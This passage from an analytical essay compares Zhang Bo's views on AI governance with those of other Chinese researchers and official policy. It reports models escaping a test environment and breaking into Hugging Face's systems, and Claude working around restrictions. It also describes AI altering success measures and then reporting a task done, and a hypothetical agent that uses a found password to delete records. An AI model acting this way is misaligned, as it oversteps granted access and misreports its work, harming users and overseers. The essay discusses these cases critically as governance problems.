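Zeng is much more alarmed than Zhang. Like Huang Tiejun, he signed the 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause, and he told 沈 (2023), a reporter at 文汇报, that developers had begun experimenting too early and too aggressively. He did not expect six months to be enough. On 4 July 2026, he told the World Peace Forum in Beijing that there had always been a risk of AI replacing humans and causing their extinction. According to 观察者网's *“AI取代人类，并导致人类灭绝的风险一直存在”* (2026), his reason was that people had not yet found a way to stop AI from exploiting human weaknesses. *From Safety Redlines to Live in Harmony with AGI*, a set of slides by Zeng, describes a long-term version of this danger, in which AI that evolves by itself uses human limitations to achieve its own goal.

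Zhang's examples at Wuzhen did not require such a dramatic loss of control. The catastrophes he has warned of depend on machines surpassing us or becoming conscious, whereas Zeng told the forum that the risk already exists.

Zeng says that nobody will ever build an AI that is mathematically certain to be safe, so people should never let AI make their decisions. Zhang similarly admits that control cannot be complete, but he draws the opposite lesson, that machines need some freedom anyway. Zeng's rule seems too strict. A self-driving car in an emergency has to brake before its passenger can decide anything, and human drivers are not provably safe either. Still, an engineer would know how to follow Zeng's rule, whereas Zhang's "a certain degree" of freedom could mean almost anything.

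They also differ on self-awareness, which Zhang considers unnecessary. Zeng wants to give models self-perception, perspective-taking and empathy, so that moral judgement comes from within, and to add outside rules. His approach might help in cases the rule-writers missed, because a model that understood the purpose of a rule could still act on that purpose. However, a model with a sense of self might also come to care about its own survival, which would make it harder to switch off. Neither man cites an experiment that would settle the question.

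### The incidents of 2026

OpenAI acknowledged in July 2026 that two of its models had escaped an isolated test environment during an internal evaluation and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, an AI platform. In October, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) described Claude taking unintended actions on real websites, mostly by working around a restriction instead of stopping.

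Zhang Bo was right that people could lose control of machines well before the machines surpassed them in everything. His explanation, that AI systems are fragile, fits these models less well. A fragile system fails when it meets something unfamiliar, but these models were capable enough to get past a barrier. In *专访张宏江* (程程, 2026), Zhang Hongjiang, the founding chairman of the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, said the OpenAI case mattered to him because nobody had designed the model with malice, yet it did unexpected harm while carrying out a task. He finds this more frightening than deliberate misuse, because such a model can devise its own behaviour without recognising the risk.

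Ma has seen a milder version in his research, where an AI sometimes changes the measure of success and then reports that it has finished the task. Better robustness would not obviously prevent either kind of behaviour, and could even make a system more effective at it. The incidents also show a risk in giving AI limited freedom within firm bounds, because the bounds on these models did not hold. Ma still regards AI as a tool and thinks the talk of doom is exaggerated. On Zhang's scale, though, these models were already first-level subjects, a kind he says people actively welcome.

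## Whom does he want to govern, and how?

Zhang wants to govern the researchers who build AI and the people who use it. In his 2022 speech at Wuzhen, he divided harmful use into deliberate misuse (滥用) and mistaken use (误用) and proposed a different remedy for each.

### Punishment and prevention

According to Logogram, Zhang said that deliberate misuse requires mandatory governance through "legal constraints and public opinion supervision", the latter being a common Chinese expression for exposure in the press. For mistaken use, he recommended rigorous evaluation, "full-process supervision" of research, development and use, and remedies prepared in advance. The division makes sense because the threat of prison, which may deter a swindler, doesn't help an honest user avoid a fault that nobody has found.

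According to Cui's report of the speech, Zhang said developers should evaluate their systems while building them. By 2023, he was also asking for "thorough evaluations and predictions" in the design of autonomous systems. Logogram sees a resemblance to California's SB 53 and the code of practice for the European Union's AI Act. Both require developers to state which risks they will test for and how the tests relate to their safeguards. The European code also calls for developers to predict when their models will pass further risk thresholds. In his recorded remarks, Zhang sets no thresholds and doesn't say what a developer must do when a test goes badly.

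Supervising the whole process is also expensive. Xue Lan, a governance scholar at Tsinghua, used the same pair of words, 滥用 and 误用, at a Beijing forum in March 2024. According to the China Development Research Foundation's 2024 summary, he said that misusing AI costs very little, while preventing its risks costs far more than the harm it might do. His claim about prevention is plausible for a bad translation but implausible for a failure that closes a hospital. Xue also described a "common ignorance" in which companies do not know what regulators care about and regulators do not know what the technology may do. Regulators who lack that knowledge could supervise the whole process and still miss the danger.

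### Faked videos and weapons

At Wuzhen, Zhang considered fraud using faked video to be a serious risk already, but dismissed the risk that people would misuse AI to create weapons. His judgement about fraud has held up. China now has special regulations for synthetic media, and officials at the 2025 Wuzhen conference were still calling for stronger enforcement against the abuse of AI (China Daily, 2025).

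His dismissal of weapons looks much worse in 2026. In April, scientists including Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell met in London and signed a statement on attacks that use AI. Tsinghua AIR's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026) summarises the statement. They warned that, on current trends, groups with limited technical skill could acquire some state-level cyberattack methods within a year. They also asked governments to work together against the spread of AI-assisted biological misuse. The meeting was the fifth in a series started by four scientists, two of whom, Andrew Yao and Zhang Yaqin, work at Zhang Bo's university.

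The statement is a forecast, not a report of an attack. But the July break-in at Hugging Face soon showed that a model could hack into a real company's systems, although no criminal was directing it. The danger in biology is harder to judge because an attacker also needs materials and laboratory skill, which instructions do not supply. Zhang spoke three weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT, but he was wrong to dismiss a future danger based on what AI could do at the time. Logogram mentions no later revision of his view.

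Weapons also show that Zhang Bo's two remedies do not match his two kinds of use neatly. After a fraud, the police can sometimes trace the money and a court can order its return. The harm from a biological attack cannot be reversed in this way, and the attacker may not fear prison. Developers would need to test before release whether a model can help with such an attack, which is the kind of evaluation Zhang Bo recommended for mistaken use. Zhang Hongjiang of the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence told 程程 that open-weight models, which anyone can download and adjust, carry a higher risk of misuse than closed ones. Nobody can recall an open-weight model if it fails a test after release, so the timing of the evaluation matters a great deal.

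### A swindler, a lawyer and an agent

Zhang's remedy suits deliberate misuse, such as when a swindler fakes a video call from a company's director and persuades a clerk to transfer money. A court can punish the swindler, and press coverage can teach other clerks to call the director back before paying. The practical difficulty is that the police must first find the swindler, who may live abroad.

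Suppose a lawyer asks a language model for precedents and cites in court a judgment that the model invented. The lawyer meant no harm, so this is mistaken use. An evaluation could have shown how often the model invents judgments, and a supervisor could have had someone check every citation. 招, 刘 and 孔 report that the roboticist Chen Xiaoping wants similar human checks, where necessary, when people use generative AI in specialised fields. The remedy would be to withdraw the document and tell the court. The model's error contributed to the harm, but a careful lawyer would have caught it, so most of the responsibility lies with the lawyer.

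In a third case, a firm tells an AI agent to remove duplicate entries from a customer database. The agent lacks permission, finds an administrator's password in another file, logs in and deletes records that the firm needed. Nobody intended harm, so this is not deliberate misuse. If the firm gave a clear instruction and followed the maker's advice, it did not use the agent wrongly either. If letting an unreliable agent near important data were itself counted as mistaken use, every machine failure would be the user's error, and 误用 would no longer distinguish users' mistakes from other failures.

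The agent's behaviour therefore belongs under Zhang Bo's other source of danger, immature technology. Other classifications cover it more directly. According to a Fudan University report, Bengio's *International AI Safety Report 2026* divides risks into malicious use, malfunction and systemic risk. Zhang Hongjiang distinguishes use by bad people, malicious design, and unexpected harm from a model designed without malice. Zhang Bo proposes to fix immature technology with third-generation AI, but a firm that has just lost its records cannot wait for it.

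He also does not say who should pay for the records, a question that firms already using agents need answered now. The agent cannot pay, since he says machines do not yet bear responsibility. The developer could have tested whether the agent respects permissions, and the firm could have kept a backup and put the password out of reach. Under a sensible rule, each would answer for the precautions it could have taken, and the developer would bear more of the loss when the firm could not have foreseen the agent's behaviour. Magdalena Skipper, the editor-in-chief of *Nature*, told a Beijing forum in March 2026 that people should make responsibility clear if AI is to gain autonomy, according to the China Development Research Foundation's 2026 summary of her session.

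### From safer machines to responsible people

Zhang told Cheng in June 2021 that development and safety governance were equally important because the industry "won't develop in a healthy way if there are safety problems". This commercial argument makes safety easier for a company to accept, but his main proposal was still to build better AI.

He returned to the subject in Hong Kong in 2023, at an AI governance forum that Tsinghua has organised since 2020 and held that year with the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology (HKUST). HKUST's *Schedule* (2023) lists him twice on 9 December, for a twenty-minute keynote in Mandarin and for five minutes of opening remarks at a session on the most capable models. Searches found no text of the keynote. According to a summary by Concordia AI, which chaired the afternoon session, Zhang said in his opening remarks that large models need effective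 technical measures and governance to prevent "abuse and misuse", which probably translates the same pair of Chinese terms as at Wuzhen. He again called for third-generation AI to solve the underlying problems.

By January 2026 his emphasis had changed. In his closing address at AGI-Next, which ChinaTalk translated, he said it was most important to govern humans, "namely, researchers and users", rather than machines. He may have changed his mind since 2021, or he may have tailored his message to a hall full of company founders. He gives no reason for this ranking in the translation, but one good reason would be that a court can fine a person but cannot punish a model.

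The phrase "researchers and users" leaves out companies, which decide when to release a product and how much access to give it. Zhang addressed companies separately, when he discussed the duties of entrepreneurs. He said he used to oppose his students starting businesses, but since large language models arrived he has thought the best of them should. He said entrepreneurs would have six kinds of responsibility and explained one, redefining how they create value. In his view, they should turn knowledge, ethics and applications into reusable tools, and make AI as widely available as water or electricity. He added that they must also take responsibility for governance and for inclusive, sustainable growth.

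The comparison with electricity supports stricter rules than Zhang asked for. Electricity companies work under safety codes and inspections, so householders do not have to rely on the companies' sense of mission. Zhang called entrepreneurship an honourable, even sacred, profession, but he proposed no penalty for neglecting its duties. Wider access would also give AI to more people who might misuse it, so the duty to spread the technology can conflict with the duty to govern it.

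### Whose words are they?

Much of this resembles Chinese official policy. In October 2023 China issued its Global AI Governance Initiative, a statement of principles for other countries to join. Xi Jinping set out his position again in his WAIC speech of 17 July 2026, which 魏 and colleagues quote at length.

| Subject | Zhang | Official policy |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | Safe, trustworthy, controllable and reliable AI (2023) | Safer, more reliable, more controllable and fairer AI (Initiative, 2023) |
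| Development and safety | "Equally important" (2021) | AI is a fine horse that should run both fast and steadily (Xi, 2026) |
| Bad use | Deliberate misuse and mistaken use, with separate remedies (2022) | Prevent abuse and malicious use (Xi, 2026) |
| Precautions | Evaluation, full-process supervision and remedies (2022) | Laws, technical monitoring, risk warnings and emergency response (Xi, 2026) |
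| Control | Necessary, but never complete (undated) | AI under human control at all times (Xi, 2026) |

The vocabulary in the first two rows is in common use. Xi asked for AI that is 安全, 可靠 and 可控 (safe, reliable and controllable) at a Politburo study session in October 2018, before any of Zhang's recorded talks on the subject. Officials therefore need not have taken the four words from Zhang, although he used them at WAIC three months before the Initiative appeared. People's Daily's *以高水平安全护航人工智能高质量发展* (2026) still quotes from the same passage of Xi's remarks. Equal weight for development and safety is also a standard formula. Sixteen Chinese organisations used it to describe national policy in *全球人工智能治理科技社团倡议* (2026), an appeal from scientific societies. No source shows that Zhang drafted or changed any of these policies, and he may have been using language that was already common.

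Zhang's separate treatment of mistaken use is more distinctive, though Xue's remark shows that Zhang is not the only one to use this pair of words. Xi's phrase 滥用恶用 ("abuse and malicious use") covers only bad use, although monitoring and emergency response would also help with accidents. Officials also want to govern researchers. At Wuzhen in 2025, they asked for better ethics guidelines for research, development and application, according to China Daily. Zhang adds the ranking of people above machines.

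The last row shows a real disagreement. Li Meng, a former vice-minister of science and technology, stated the official view even more firmly in March 2026. According to the China Development Research Foundation, he said that humanity must resolutely prevent AI from acquiring abilities beyond human control. Zhang and Xi both ask for international cooperation, and Zhang wants standards that serve all of humanity. In his speech, Xi also criticised countries that stretch the idea of national security in AI. Logogram quotes no such complaint from Zhang.

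### When speed and safety conflict

"Equally important" is no guide when a company has to choose. Suppose a company would earn 10 million yuan more by launching a model now than by testing it for another three months. Without the tests, the model has a 5% chance of a failure that would do 1 billion yuan of damage, of which the company would pay a tenth. The company's own expected loss is 0.05 × 100 million = 5 million yuan, so it launches. But the total expected loss is 0.05 × 1 billion = 50 million yuan, so it should have waited.

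Zhang's commercial argument for safety persuades this company only if the company itself bears enough of the damage. A law that made it pay for all the damage would change its decision, but according to Logogram, Zhang asked for mandatory rules against deliberate misuse, and this company intends no harm. He could fix this by also making evaluation compulsory and letting a bad result delay the launch. Safety would then take priority over speed in that case, whatever its importance in general. Li Meng left the same gap when he listed speed alongside safety and control as goals for AI without ranking them.

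Gong Ke, who heads a Chinese institute for AI development strategy, offers a rough ranking. The headline of his October 2026 interview with 徐路易, *对话龚克*, says that AI development must go together with safety and that not developing is the greatest danger. He argues that nobody should hold back development by demanding absolute safety. But he wants much the same precautions as Zhang Bo, including monitoring throughout a system's life, and wants engineers to build ethical rules into their designs.

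Gong is right that delay can lead to deaths, for example when a safe diagnostic tool reaches hospitals late. But few of those asking for caution want to stop everything. The same article mentions an open letter from about 400 scientists, who asked for an international body to coordinate safeguards and incident reports for AI systems capable of cyberattacks. A company could meet that demand and keep developing. "Not developing" also poorly describes a three-month delay, which is the choice companies more often face.

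Zhang Hongjiang would settle the conflict the other way. In September 2026 he told Yicai Global that "we should focus more energy and resources" on testing than on expanding what models can do (*Far Greater Priority Should be Given to AI Security, Insider Says*, 2026). He compared AI with nuclear power stations, where most research money now goes to safety. He does not trust companies or countries to restrain themselves, and wants international supervision. He admits that this is harder than nuclear inspection, because software leaves no trace that a satellite or seismometer can detect.

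Zhang Bo's proposal is the most useful of the three for a manager with a budget, because he specifies where to spend additional money. It could still fail if the tests it funds miss the dangerous behaviour, or if a rival country spends nothing on tests and pulls ahead. Zhang Hongjiang accepts that when one country stops, another will catch up, so he thinks national interests have to give way. Zhang Bo also wants cooperation, but has not said what any country should give up for it.

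### Can rules for people restrain an agent?

Governing people may not be enough when a machine acts by itself. An agent can take a hundred steps before its user has read the first, and fines won't deter it. Gao Wen, who directs the Peng Cheng Laboratory in Shenzhen, prefers a safeguard built into the machine. He told a forum in Shanghai in September 2024 that developers should design and install a switch in AI, much as a carmaker fits brakes while building a car. According to Wenhui Daily (2024), he considers this practical whether or not the time has come to slow AI down.

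Zhang could reply that developers have to install the switches. A law requiring them to do so governs researchers and also makes the machine safer, so his contrast between governing humans and governing machines is less sharp than it sounds. His full-process supervision also helps with a timing problem that the bioethicist Matthew Liao described at the same forum. Regulators who step in early can steer a technology but cannot easily predict its later risks, while those who wait can only look back at a technology already in use. Supervision from research through to use would let regulators steer a technology early and still review it once it is in use.

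It would also require access to the research, since outsiders can hardly govern researchers whose work they never see. Skipper complained that private companies do most of the leading AI research, often without publishing it or submitting it to peer review. At the Hong Kong forum where Zhang spoke in 2023, the political scientist Gao Qiqi argued that oversight should include third-party audits, which Zhang's scheme probably needs.

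An auditor might still approve a barrier that a capable model later gets around, as OpenAI's models did in July. By then, a rule for researchers can only determine who is responsible for the damage. Preparing for failure in advance would matter most at that point, though Zhang described it least of his remedies for mistaken use. Someone has to keep copies of the data where the agent cannot reach them, and a person on duty needs the authority to disconnect it without needing approval from the sales department.
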